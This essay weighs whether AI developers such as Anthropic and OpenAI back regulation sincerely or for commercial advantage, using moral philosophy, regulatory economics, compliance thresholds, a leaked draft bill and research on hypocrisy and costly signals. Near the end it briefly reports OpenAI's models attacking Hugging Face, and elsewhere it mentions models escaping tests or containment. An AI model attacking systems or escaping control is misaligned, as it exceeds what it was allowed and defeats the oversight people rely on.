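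A company's commercial advantage has little bearing on whether the rule it supports is good. A seat-belt manufacturer that lobbies for compulsory seat belts will sell more of them, but the belts will save just as many lives. Profit matters more when we decide how much credit to give the company, and it matters most when somebody drafts the rule, because small changes in wording can decide which companies pay.

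### Kant's shopkeeper

Philosophers say that a right act has moral worth when the person who does it deserves credit for it. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant describes a shopkeeper who charges everyone the same price, so that even a child can safely buy from him. The shopkeeper does this because a reputation for honesty is good for business. Kant concludes that the shopkeeper's honesty has no moral worth, but doesn't suggest that he should have cheated the child.

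In 1979 Richard Henson asked what Kant could say about someone who would have done the right thing from duty alone, and also from self-interest alone. He offered two models of when such an act earns credit. The first is like a battle citation for a soldier who wins a hard fight, and gives credit only when duty has to prevail without help from other motives. The second is like a fitness report on whether a soldier is up to the job, and gives credit if duty would have been enough by itself, even if self-interest also favored the act.

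Barbara Herman replied in 1981 that the fitness report is too generous. A shopkeeper's sense of duty might be enough to keep him honest while honesty pays, but give way as soon as cheating pays better. His honesty would then depend on the market. Herman judges his honesty by the motive he actually acts on. He may welcome the profit, as long as it isn't why he is honest.

On her view, an executive can deserve full credit for supporting a law that enriches his company, if he supports it because it would protect people.

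More recent accounts give duty a smaller role. Nomy Arpaly gives Huckleberry Finn credit for helping Jim escape from slavery, even though Huck believes this is wrong, because he responds to Jim's humanity, which is what makes helping him right. Julia Markovits argued in 2010 that an act has moral worth to the extent that the agent's reasons for doing it are the reasons that make it right. In her example, a fanatical dog-lover deserves credit for risking his life to rescue some strangers, even though he would have abandoned them if his dog had needed him.

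Paulina Sliwa sets a stricter standard than Markovits. She holds that the agent must care about doing what is right and know that the act is right, since otherwise he may do the right thing by luck. An executive who supported a testing law because he feared a biological attack, but never checked whether the law would make such an attack less likely, might meet Markovits's standard but not Sliwa's.

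An executive who supports a law today for the right reasons deserves credit, even if he would drop it as soon as his company's lead was at stake. But legislators should not count on his support next year.

### Whether a company can have a motive

It is less obvious that Anthropic or OpenAI can have a motive than that Amodei or Altman can. Peter French argued in 1979 that a company can have one because its decision-making structure, with its own rules and policies, turns what various people want into something the company does for reasons of its own. Manuel Velasquez thinks that only people have intentions, and that talk of a company's intentions is a figure of speech.

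In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit give French's side some support by showing that a group's judgments can differ from those of most of its members. Suppose three directors agree that their company should support a bill only if the danger is serious and the bill would reduce it.

| Director | Is the danger serious? | Would the bill reduce it? | Support the bill? |
|---|---|---|---|
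| First | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second | Yes | No | No |
| Third | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the directors vote on the two reasons and follow the result, the company will support the bill even though two of the three directors oppose it. The company will have a clear reason for its support, but only one director will fully share that reason.

Anthropic's structure is some evidence that it has a motive besides profit. It is a public benefit corporation, which lets its directors weigh a public purpose against shareholders' returns. It also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Amodei describes as an independent body designed to hold the company to its mission. But a company's daily work can depart from the purpose in its charter, as it can from any other policy.

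We can tell whether profit determines a company's support for a bill by asking what would change its decision. If the safety team, the lawyers and the finance department all favour the bill, but the company would withdraw its support only if the finance department objected, then the company's decision depends on profit, whatever the other two believe.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

The economist George Stigler gave the classic account of regulatory capture in 1971, arguing that it is the norm. In 1983 his fellow economist Bruce Yandle explained why rules that benefit an industry often have sincere supporters as well. In the American South, Baptists wanted to ban Sunday alcohol sales because they thought they were wrong. Bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, gained from the same ban because it closed their legal competitors one day a week. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason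 to vote for it.

Air pollution regulation is a better example of what can go wrong. In 1977 Congress in effect made new coal-fired power stations install scrubbers, which remove sulphur from smoke, even if they burned low-sulphur coal. Environmentalists wanted cleaner air, while mining interests in the eastern states, where the coal was high in sulphur, wanted to stop power stations from switching to cleaner western coal. A plain limit on emissions would have let each station choose the cheaper method. The pollution justified a law, but commercial interests helped make that law more expensive than it needed to be.

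An AI developer can sincerely want regulation to prevent harm and also profit from it. Legislators who suspect this have a reason to check who gains from each clause of the developer's proposal, but not to assume that the danger is imaginary.

Sacks and his opponents also have financial interests, but these don't make their arguments wrong. Gizmodo's *Trump AI Czar Is Trying to Take Down Anthropic AI* points out that Sacks made much of his fortune by investing in technology companies. Reid Hoffman, who defended Anthropic against him as "one of the good guys", is a partner at a firm that has invested in the company.

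### Fixed costs

Sacks's economic argument holds whatever Amodei's motives are. Some compliance costs, such as lawyers, security staff and audits, hardly grow with the size of the business. If these came to $50 million a quarter, Anthropic would pay about 0.3% of its revenue, which was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to a securities filing that Fortune reported in November. A start-up with $50 million in quarterly revenue would pay all of it.

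Sacks points out that firms adapting many small models for business customers could face an even heavier burden. If testing cost $1 million per model, a lab that released four models a year would pay $4 million, while a firm that built 200 custom models would pay $200 million.

Delay, however, can cost the leading companies more. A frontier developer earns back much of a model's cost in the few months before rivals catch up. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about $1.3 billion a week. If a new model would raise that by 5%, each week of delay would cost the company about $65 million, more than the whole compliance bill in the example. The loss would be smaller if rivals also had to wait and customers had no better model to switch to.

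*David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026) compares AI companies to restaurants. Big chains probably find food-safety rules easier to follow than family restaurants do, yet San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants, and diners are better off with the rules. The comparison shows that fixed costs needn't destroy competition, but opening a restaurant is cheap, and the frontier has only about five companies. A better answer is that anyone who wants to join them must already spend billions on chips. Compliance costs of $50 million would be a nuisance to a developer spending $2 billion a year. The fixed costs would mainly hurt firms well behind the frontier, so it matters whether the rules apply to them.

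### Who would have to comply

In August, Amodei wrote that Anthropic tries very hard to make proposals that "disadvantage (slow down) frontier AI companies" and help smaller ones, Kahn reports. He pointed out that many of the rules Anthropic has supported exempt companies whose revenue or spending on training is below a certain level.

Amodei's June essay mentions only a computing threshold, but the framework his company published with it adds a financial one. The rules would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (the basic calculations a chip performs), and only if the developer earns more than $500 million from AI or spends more than $1 billion on AI research and development. California's SB 53 sets the computing threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶. It puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, but smaller developers above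 the computing threshold must still publish basic information about new models and report serious incidents.

Applied to three invented companies, the thresholds give these results:

| Developer | Largest model | SB 53 | Anthropic's framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up with $50 million in revenue and $200 million in research spending | 3 × 10²⁵ | Exempt | Exempt |
| New laboratory with no revenue and $1.5 billion in research spending | 3 × 10²⁶ | Lighter duties | All duties |
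| Software company with $600 million in AI revenue | 3 × 10²⁵ | Exempt | All duties |

The start-up in Sacks's argument is therefore exempt from both. His objection fits the software company much better. A $50 million annual bill would take about 8% of its AI revenue, even though its model is far from the frontier. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his point that leading models take roughly 10²⁷ FLOPs, a hundred times the proposed threshold.

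The computing threshold alone would do little to protect start-ups. A chip that performs 400 trillion useful operations a second needs about 7 million hours to reach 10²⁵ operations, which costs about $14 million at $2 an hour. Many start-ups can raise that much, and the price will probably fall. Nearly all of their protection comes from the financial conditions. In October Sacks wrote that some of Anthropic's ideas could be reasonable "if limited to true frontier companies" but that its draft bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). That would be a serious exaggeration unless the law dropped the financial conditions, in which case the worry would be reasonable. Anthropic could meet much of his objection by raising the computing threshold to 10²⁶, as in SB 53.

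Exemptions have problems too. Frazier (2026), in *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults*, notes that start-ups dispute that the $500 million threshold frees them from extra compliance work. A large customer might demand the same paperwork from every supplier, for instance. A sharp threshold also penalises growth. A company whose revenue rose from $490 million to $510 million would gain $20 million but face a $50 million bill, which might persuade its owners to sell to a larger rival.

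Exempting small developers can also leave dangerous models unregulated. VandeHei and Allen's December article followed Sacks's argument with the reply that safety advocates have long warned about smaller models, especially ones that users can download and customise until few safeguards remain. A law that exempts those models protects the public less if they are dangerous, but Sacks is right that covering them would make small developers pay for compliance.

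In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose regulating large developers rather than particular models or uses, which would partly solve this problem. Each company would need only one safety programme, so the firm with 200 custom models would no longer face 200 separate bills. But a small company with one very dangerous model would still not be covered.

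Regulation could also give Anthropic an advantage over developers of open models. Anthropic sells access to models that it runs itself, so it can withdraw one that turns out to be dangerous, whereas a developer can't withdraw a model that people have already downloaded. Regulators who had to be confident of a model's safety before release would therefore have good reason to demand more from open developers, and Anthropic would gain from that even if no start-up paid a fee. Amodei says he wants rules that leave room for open models and address their specific risks. How much room the rules leave would depend on what a developer had to prove before release.

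### Karpf's argument

Dave Karpf, who studies technology and politics, complains that Amodei's proposals "all benefit Anthropic" and that Amodei will revise them when they get in the company's way. Amodei wants the government to require every developer to do the kind of testing and auditing that Anthropic already does, which would cost Anthropic little and its rivals more. Karpf does not oppose regulation itself, and he thinks Amodei believes what he says.

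Other evidence also suggests that Amodei's proposals would protect Anthropic's commercial position. In September he wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". His framework ties fines to a company's global revenue, so Google and Meta, with their huge advertising revenues, would probably pay much more than Anthropic for the same violation. He also wants tighter controls on chip exports, which would hold back Chinese competitors.

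But "all" is too strong. In June Amodei suggested that taxes on relevant companies could pay for income support if AI destroyed a lot of jobs, and that AI companies should cover the electricity price increases their data centres cause. In November he wrote that complying with safety rules shouldn't protect developers from lawsuits, as Parekh recounts. Anthropic would bear its share of these costs.

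That Anthropic already follows the rules it proposes is also weaker evidence about its motives than Karpf thinks. A company would ask the government to require its existing practices whether it wanted to burden its rivals or had adopted those practices because it thought everyone should. Critics who demand that developers act first can't fairly treat doing so as evidence of a scheme.

Karpf is more convincing about the details. Amodei compares outside evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but the government sends those supervisors and can punish the banks. Karpf asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators with the same skills earned a fifth as much, they would eventually apply to work there, and if Anthropic's own backers paid them properly, they would depend on the people they were supposed to check. He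 compares this to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before Enron collapsed. Amodei's November proposal to put evaluators into law answers part of this objection, and would answer more of it if the government chose the evaluators and paid them from a levy on all developers.

Karpf also wrote that Amodei wanted to trust the industry to regulate itself. That doesn't fit the June proposal, which would let the government block models, and it fits even less with the November proposal, which would let the government block training too.

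Karpf thinks Amodei would have delayed the share listing if he were worried enough. But a delay wouldn't in itself have slowed the development of any model, and Amodei could say that Anthropic needed the money to keep its influence. The listing is better evidence about the future, because Anthropic now has public shareholders who paid for growth and will make it harder for any chief executive to support a rule that reduces it. Investors knew from the September essay that Amodei wanted to slow down, but they didn't learn of the six-week training delay or his plan for a compulsory waiting period until 11 days after the shares began trading.

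Karpf goes further in his newsletter, writing that Amodei's moral concerns and his self-interest "cannot be" aligned. They sometimes are, since a disaster caused by a Claude model would ruin Anthropic as well as hurt the public. The problem arises when they diverge, as they did in the company's draft bill.

### The leaked bill

In October *Politico* published a bill that Anthropic had been showing to a few congressional offices. The bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026).

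Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, compares it with the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had introduced in July. He found Anthropic's version better on security, on models that escape containment and on automated research. It was weaker in other ways:

- Outside evaluators could certify themselves, so they might compete to offer developers the cheapest and least troublesome audit.
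- The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to block a model. The court would have to consider how blocking it might harm the developer, its users and the public, but the bill didn't mention the harm of leaving it available.
- The department could never set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model.
- The bill would override state laws on frontier AI, and stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risks.

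The bill was weaker than what Amodei had publicly asked for. In June he wanted evaluators that the government would authorise and inspect, and his company's framework opposed overriding state laws unless a federal law was at least as strong as its own proposal. The bill is therefore the best evidence for Karpf's view.

Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered the critics in a post reproduced in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Cimino wrote that the draft didn't contain everything Anthropic wanted, that its risk threshold came from California law, and that the company would revise the section on state laws. He defended the role of the courts, arguing that the power to halt a model needs protection against abuse.

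Anthropic had a legitimate reason to worry about abuse, since the government had forced it to suspend two models that summer. Mowshowitz takes that danger seriously, but replies that some AI disasters would be irreversible, so the government should be able to take a model down first and argue about it in court afterwards. He thinks Anthropic put its business first. A company that had just lost several weeks of sales to a government order might write the same clause out of self-interest or a sincere fear of arbitrary power, and the people who wrote it may not know which motive was stronger.

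By the end of November Amodei was asking for more than the draft had offered. He wanted federal law mainly to set minimum standards that states could add to, and the government to have the power to stop training runs through a defined process that would prevent secret or arbitrary decisions. Either the criticism had changed his position or the draft had never reflected what he really wanted.

Whatever a developer's motives, legislators shouldn't let Anthropic or any other company write the final text of the rules. They need developers to tell them what a test costs, how long it takes and what it can miss, but they can get this through public testimony and written comments. People with no stake in the result should choose the thresholds, the evaluators and the grounds for blocking a model. An agency should also be able to update the thresholds, because a company that helped to set them would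 otherwise benefit for years from any mistake in its favour.

### Telling the motives apart

A developer gives the best evidence of its motives when it supports a rule that would hurt it more than its rivals. Amodei's proposed waiting period could become such a rule, depending on how the law defined the "significantly more capable" models it would cover. A law that compared each model with the best one anywhere would usually make only the leader wait, so the others could catch up. If the law instead compared each model with its developer's previous one, every developer would wait and their order would stay much the same. Anthropic, which led in the autumn, would lose more under the first version, so its support for that version would be good evidence that it isn't just protecting its lead.

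The same test applies to the other companies. A cap on computing power would hurt developers with the most chips most, so support for one would be impressive from Google but not from a company short of chips. We can't yet learn much about OpenAI from Altman and Brockman's limit on superintelligence, because it has no number and nobody can work out how much it would hurt the company.

Market position is harder to use as a test. Miller, in *Anthropic Armageddon*, observes that Anthropic was once a small firm and now wants to build "a protective moat" around its business. Anthropic's demands have indeed grown along with its market share. In 2024 Amodei had mixed feelings about SB 1047, and two years later he wanted a federal agency with the power to block models. But the models also became much more dangerous in those two years, so either commercial interest or concern about the risk could explain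 the change. We would learn more if Anthropic fell behind and kept asking for the same law. Musk urged American governors to regulate AI in 2017, when he was on OpenAI's board, and backed SB 1047 in 2024, when he owned a rival, xAI. He kept supporting regulation after his position changed, but nobody knows whether he would still support it if xAI took the lead.

Congress could create some of this evidence by writing part of a law now to take effect in, say, 2029. No developer can be confident of leading the field by then, so each would have less reason to ask for a rule that favours the leader. This wouldn't work for the most urgent measures, but it would suit the rules on who appoints evaluators and who may revise the thresholds.

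A developer that mainly wants good regulation should be willing to accept a bill it didn't write. Anthropic endorsed one such bill, SB 53, but then circulated a federal draft that was weaker in important ways than one already before Congress. Senate Democrats are preparing AI legislation for the new session, according to Parekh. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each published the changes they wanted to that legislation, with an estimate of how much each change would save them, readers could compare the lists and see which objections happened to protect the company making them.

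## Why people condemn hypocrites, and what that does to trust in AI companies

Few voters will read an AI developer's amendments to a bill or work out who gains from each clause. Most will judge the developer's leaders by what they hear them say and what they see the company do. Psychologists have studied how people react when words and actions don't match, mostly using short stories about ordinary people and sometimes about companies.

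### The false-signalling theory

A runner who condemns doping implies to her teammates that she doesn't dope. If she does, she has misled them and gained their good opinion at the expense of the people she condemned. *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?* (Jordan, Sommers and colleagues, 2017) calls this false signalling and argues that it is why people judge hypocrites so harshly. Other plausible explanations are that hypocrites are inconsistent, that they may lack self-control, and that they often know they are doing wrong. Jordan and her colleagues ran five studies to tell these explanations apart, and the Association for Psychological Science's *We Dislike Hypocrites Because They Deceive Us* describes those studies.

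In the first study, 619 people read four stories, about a runner taking drugs, a student cheating on a chemistry exam, an employee missing a deadline and a member of a hiking club having an affair. In each story somebody condemned the bad behaviour. Participants thought better of a character who condemned it, but only when they had no information about how that character behaved. In the next study, condemning bad behaviour improved a character's reputation more than saying that he didn't do it himself.

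The third study compared hypocrites with liars. All the participants read about a character who downloaded music illegally, and they thought less of him if he had condemned illegal downloading than if he had falsely denied doing it. Only the liar said anything untrue about himself, but the hypocrite misled people more effectively if condemnation is the more convincing way to appear innocent.

The best evidence comes from the fourth study, on what Jordan and her colleagues call honest hypocrites, who condemned something but admitted that they sometimes did it themselves. They were as inconsistent as ordinary hypocrites and had no more self-control, but they hadn't misled anyone. Participants judged them no worse than people who did the same thing and kept quiet about it. In the last study, the hypocrite admitted to an unrelated but equally serious wrong, and participants didn't forgive him.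 So a confession helps only if it corrects the false impression.

These were online studies of strangers in invented stories that left no doubt about what the hypocrites had done. Jordan and Sommers (2022), in *When does moral engagement risk triggering a hypocrite penalty?*, conclude from later research that hypocrites can be judged more harshly than ordinary wrongdoers but aren't always. In a comparison of the United States, Japan and Indonesia, people in all three countries condemned an employee's minor misdeed more harshly if he had preached against it, but the difference was larger among Americans.

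A hypocrite can also mislead people about his conduct while telling the truth about his beliefs. Yu, Contreras-Huerta and colleagues (2022) scanned the brains of 62 British residents while they decided whether to make money by inflicting pain on others. The participants then judged other people who had made the same choices. Those who blamed others for what they had done themselves tended to show more signs of guilt, which suggests that they believed in the standard they applied. An AI executive who looks like a hypocrite may likewise sincerely believe that AI is dangerous.

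### When people call a mismatch hypocrisy

False signalling doesn't explain every case. In one study, 75% of students thought it hypocritical for a tattooed parent to forbid her daughter to get a tattoo, although few people would doubt the parent's sincerity. *From inconsistency to hypocrisy* (Effron, O'Connor and colleagues, 2018) proposes a broader theory, that people see hypocrisy when somebody claims a moral benefit he hasn't earned, such as looking or feeling virtuous, being trusted, or having the right to tell others what to do. Misleading people is one way to get such a benefit. *Moral Cleansing as Hypocrisy* (O'Connor, Effron and Lucas) applies the theory to private acts of charity that make someone feel better about himself than he deserves.

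The difference between the theories matters for AI because everyone knows that OpenAI and Anthropic train frontier models. When Altman or Amodei calls for limits, he can hardly mislead the public about that, but he could mislead people about things they can't see, such as how fast his company is moving or what its lobbyists are asking for. If false signalling fully explains why people condemn hypocrites, they should resent hidden lobbying much more than open racing. If Effron and his colleagues are right, open racing can annoy people too, because the leader enjoys a reputation for responsibility while his company collects the revenue.

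In their model, an audience must first notice that words and deeds differ, and then it decides why. Their review covers several experiments on the second step, each with a plausible parallel in AI.

| What participants read | How they judged it | Possible parallel for an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| A student promoted safe sex on campus radio, either before or after failing to practise it | More hypocritical if the student promoted it first | Racing after a call for restraint looks worse than racing before it |
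| Someone preached against a thing she used to do, and either had or hadn't suffered for doing it | More entitled to preach if she had suffered | A developer that has paid heavily for an accident gets a better hearing when it warns others |
| A political leader abandoned a position that he had defended on either moral or practical grounds | More hypocritical if his grounds were moral | Dropping a pledge that the company called a duty does more damage than dropping a technical policy |
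| An executive who had promoted racial equality gave promotions to five white employees and neither of two black ones | More hypocritical if he gave a racist reason, but less blameworthy if he cited their performance | A good safety record may excuse a doubtful decision but makes an obvious breach look worse |

The speaker's confidence and competence also matter. According to *Which of the following two people is more of a hypocrite?*, a summary from SPSP, a society of social psychologists, people seem more hypocritical when they violate a belief they expressed with confidence than one they expressed with doubt, because we don't expect confident people to change their minds. Dong and colleagues (2021) found a "calculating hypocrites effect", in which people judge hypocrites more harshly if they seem competent, even at something unrelated. AI leaders tend to be confident and nearly everyone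 considers them clever, so people may judge them more harshly for any hypocrisy.

### Companies that preach

People judge hypocrisy in organisations much as they do in individuals. In 2009 Tillmann Wagner, Richard Lutz and Barton Weitz told consumers about a company's social responsibility policy and about conduct that contradicted it, and varied which came first. Like the student on the radio, the company seemed more hypocritical if it announced the policy before violating it. In a further study, the company could limit the damage by preparing consumers for bad news.

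Some evidence also comes from real companies. Janney and Gove studied firms that had backdated stock options, pretending to have granted them on a day when the shares were cheaper. Share prices fell further at firms that had earlier advertised their good governance than at firms whose social programmes had nothing to do with governance. But Westphal and Zajac found that shareholders rewarded companies for announcing governance reforms whether or not they carried them out, so a company can profit from an empty promise as long as nobody checks.

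An AI company may benefit less from candour than the honest hypocrites did. Wagner, Korschun and Troebs find in *Deconstructing corporate hypocrisy* that people see a company as hypocritical either because it deceives them or because it behaves inconsistently. A candid company avoids the deception but can still be inconsistent.

Lewin and Warren report a theory that people will judge a company more harshly for pledging to act on climate change while lobbying against environmental regulation than for missing a target. Lobbying suggests a hidden motive, while a company can miss a target through bad luck or incompetence. If this is right, OpenAI's support for a moratorium on state AI laws should do more harm to its reputation than its failure to provide the computing power it had promised for safety research. But the theory is about other industries, and the prediction assumes that people know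 about both actions.

### Doing good for gain

Even a company that keeps its word may get little credit if it profits from doing so. *Tainted Altruism* (Newman and Cain, 2014) opens with Daniel Pallotta, whose company raised more than $305 million for charity in nine years. The public was outraged to learn that the company was run for profit and that he earned almost $400,000 a year, and the company collapsed. Pallotta reported that donations from one annual event then fell from $71 million to $11 million.

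Newman and Cain ran four experiments to test whether people judge a good deed done for gain more harshly than a selfish act that does no good. The table gives participants' average ratings, from 1 to 9, of how moral the person or company was.

| Experiment | Participants | Some good, with a personal gain | No charitable good |
|---|---|---|---|
| A man volunteers at a woman's workplace to win her affection | 162 | 4.75 (homeless shelter) | 5.62 (coffee shop) |
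| A promoter takes a share of the money he raises | 93 | 5.53 (for a charity) | 6.24 (for a corporation) |
| A business owner spends millions to attract customers | 145, in four groups | 5.70 (on donations) | 6.34 (on advertising) |
| The same owner, with a reminder of what else he could have done | Two of the same four groups | 6.53 (on donations) | 5.49 (on advertising) |
| The clothing company Gap gives half the profit on some products to fight disease | 206 | 5.93 (donation and profit mentioned) | 5.86 (campaign not mentioned) |

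In the promoter experiment, participants also had to choose between his firm and a cheaper one. Those running a corporation were willing to give up an average of about $59,000 to avoid hiring him, while those running the imaginary charity were willing to give up about $173,000 in donations. These participants were therefore willing to leave the charity with less money to stop the promoter from getting rich.

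Newman and Cain attribute the effect to what people compare the act with. When someone profits from a donation, people imagine him giving without profiting, and he looks bad by comparison. When someone just buys advertising, it doesn't occur to them that he could have given the money away. In the third experiment, a one-line reminder of that alternative reversed the result. People who saw the shelter and the coffee shop side by side rated the two men as about equally moral.

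The original samples were small, and the differences were mostly under a point. The Gap experiment is also weaker than the others, because mentioning the profit removed nearly all the moral credit the company got for its donation but didn't make people rate it below a company with no campaign. Still, FORRT's *Tainted Altruism*, an entry in an atlas of replications, records one attempt to repeat the work, which succeeded. In that 2022 study, Alcala and colleagues repeated the promoter and business-owner experiments with 501 Americans.

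Anthropic's support for regulation resembles the owner's donation because it may both protect the public and help the company. People may therefore think less of Amodei for proposing a law that suits Anthropic than of Zuckerberg for proposing none. If the reminder works for companies too, they should think better of Amodei after hearing that he could have spent the same money fighting regulation. Participants who read about only one of the volunteers thought helping at the shelter did at least as much good as helping at the coffee shop, so the taint affected their view of the man much more than of his work. Voters might similarly distrust Amodei's motives and still think his law would be useful, though the promoter experiment suggests that some would turn down a good law because he gained from it.

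### What candour can do for an AI company

None of these experiments involved an AI company, so any prediction about one is inferred from studies of individuals or other industries. The false-signalling studies suggest that a leader who says "racing is dangerous, and we are doing it too" will make people less angry than one who condemns the race and lets them assume that his own company is more careful. The admission has to concern the fault he condemns. Amodei's concession that Anthropic's lead "also accelerates the field" meets this condition, whereas his remark that the company has made many mistakes is more like the confession to an unrelated wrong. Even then, people will at best judge him as they would someone who races without preaching.

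People's reaction to "we are racing and cannot stop alone" is harder to predict, because the statement is partly an admission and partly an excuse. The honest hypocrites said their conduct was wrong, whereas a company that uses the level-playing-field defence says its conduct is acceptable as long as its rivals do the same. People don't like that sort of flexibility.

*On Being Honest About Dishonesty* (Huppert, Herzog and colleagues, 2023) reports six studies with 3,545 participants in total. Participants judged speakers who said either "It is never okay to lie" or "It is sometimes okay to lie" and then told equivalent lies. They judged the flexible speakers more harshly, even though those speakers had described their own behaviour accurately and very few participants believed that lying is never acceptable. Participants took the absolute statement as a better sign of future honesty, despite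 having just learned that the speaker had lied. In five of the studies, the gap in moral ratings was between about a third and two-thirds of a standard deviation, which is moderate to fairly large for this kind of research. American government officials also expected people to punish flexibility.

This result is discouraging for anyone who wants companies to be frank. Anthropic replaced a promise to pause with a policy that depends partly on what its rivals do. The new policy describes more accurately what the company would do, but Huppert and her colleagues' findings suggest that the public may trust it less, and might even have forgiven a broken promise more readily. Other companies could conclude that they should make absolute promises and hope that nobody tests them. But the findings are about lying, which is a familiar part of daily life, and people may want something different from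 a company whose product could kill them. A leader who wants to be candid would probably do better to say that his company is adding to the danger than to say that it has a right to do so.

Public reaction is easier to predict when a company implies that it behaves better than its rivals. If its leader calls another developer reckless and its own model then escapes from a test, people will probably condemn it more than a company that had the same accident but had never criticised anyone. This is a good reason for AI leaders to ask for rules without attacking their competitors.

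But candour won't satisfy everyone. *The motivated appeal to hypocrisy* argues that people usually accuse someone of hypocrisy when his message threatens them, because the accusation helps them dismiss it. London Business School's *What drives disagreement about moral hypocrisy?* (2024) reports that people are quicker to accuse their enemies and defend their friends, partly because they disagree about how similar two actions are. Someone who dislikes regulation will see little difference between asking for a rule that binds every developer and promising to follow it alone, while a supporter of Anthropic will think the difference obvious. An admission from Amodei is unlikely to change either person's mind.

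Accusing a developer of hypocrisy can still be useful. University at Buffalo's *New theory explains moral reaction to hypocrisy* (2025) describes a game-theory model of true and false signals by Schaefer and Jeffers, who think that blaming hypocrites helps keep moral communication reliable. They suggest asking whether a particular accusation does this or only attracts attention. A critic who uncovers a developer's private lobbying against a law it praises in public helps people judge what that developer says next, but pointing out that Anthropic trains large models doesn't, because people already know it.

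### Surveys of trust

Americans didn't trust AI companies much even before the appeals of 2026. Pew Research Center reported in April 2025 that 59% of adults and 55% of the AI experts it surveyed had little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly. Gallup and Bentley University found that in 2025, 31% of Americans trusted businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly, up from 21% in 2023.

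These surveys measure distrust but not its causes. People may distrust AI companies because of their warnings, their products, the threat to jobs or a general dislike of big business. Trust also rose from 21% to 31% while AI leaders were warning about their technology and racing to build it, which doesn't fit well with the idea that this mismatch has been destroying trust. But Gallup's question covers every business that uses AI, most of which have never warned about extinction.

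No published survey or experiment seems to have measured whether people trust an AI warning less because the speaker's company is racing. Such an experiment would be cheap to run. Participants would all read the same warning and proposed law, but the speaker would be either the head of a company that is racing, the head of one that has stopped, or a retired researcher with no stake in the matter. Half the people who read about the racing company would also read its leader's admission that it is adding to the danger. The experimenters would then ask separately whether participants trusted the speaker, believed the warning and supported the law, because in the experiments on climate advocates, a researcher's wasteful house badly damaged his credibility but only slightly reduced support for his policies.

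### What an insincere company would not do

If people distrust a company's words, it can try to convince them with an act that an insincere company wouldn't want to copy. Economists call this a costly signal. Michael Spence made the idea famous in 1973 with the example of job applicants, who can show their ability by finishing a degree that less able applicants would find too hard to be worth the effort.

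Suppose that a reputation for caution is worth $1 billion to an AI company, in customers, recruits and goodwill from regulators. An insincere company will do anything that earns this reputation for less than $1 billion. A sincere company also cares about safety for its own sake, so it will pay more, say up to $1.5 billion. Both companies would therefore take a step that costs $400 million, but only the sincere one would take a step that costs $1.2 billion, so only the more expensive step helps us tell them apart.

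Many of the companies' actions involve far too little sacrifice to pass this test. Signing the White House accord required almost none, since there is no penalty for ignoring it. Anthropic's two gifts to Public First Action totaled $40 million, about five hours of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and the company may benefit from the laws the group supports.

The six-week training delay is a more serious candidate. If a new model would raise Anthropic's revenue by 5%, as in the earlier example, six weeks would cost it about $390 million. But Anthropic's shares rose sharply on the day Amodei announced the delay. If even a small part of that rise was due to the announcement, shareholders gained more than they lost, and an insincere company might have done the same. Still, Anthropic couldn't have been sure that investors would react so well, so the decision is some evidence that it was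 willing to make a sacrifice. The cost of the 14-day wait is harder to estimate because the wait doesn't stop Anthropic from selling the new model.

A company can also show sincerity by doing something that would seriously harm it only if it were dishonest. Letting in outside evaluators takes up some of a careful developer's staff time and risks leaks, but it could ruin a developer that was hiding failed tests. This is more efficient than giving up revenue, provided that the evaluators can publish what they find and the company can't dismiss them for it. If Anthropic or OpenAI can decide what the evaluators publish, a dishonest company could let them in on the same terms.

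A company could similarly back a promise with money. Suppose it deposits $2 billion with an independent trustee and loses the money if evaluators find that it has broken a safety commitment. A sincere company that sees a 5% chance of losing the deposit has an expected loss of $100 million, and would accept that for a reputation worth $1 billion. If a company expects to break the promise and sees a 60% chance of being found out, its expected loss is $1.2 billion, which is more than the reputation is worth, so it would refuse. The commitment would have to be precise enough for the evaluators to recognise a breach, and Anthropic's old promise to pause might not have been.

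OpenAI embarrassed itself by disclosing that its models had attacked Hugging Face. The disclosure is weaker evidence of the company's honesty than it would have been if nobody else had known, since Hugging Face could have revealed the attack itself.

Costly signals are also better evidence of sincerity than of good judgment. A developer could willingly lose $1.2 billion on a delay that barely reduced the danger. Anyone deciding whether to rely on its safety claims would still need to see the test results.
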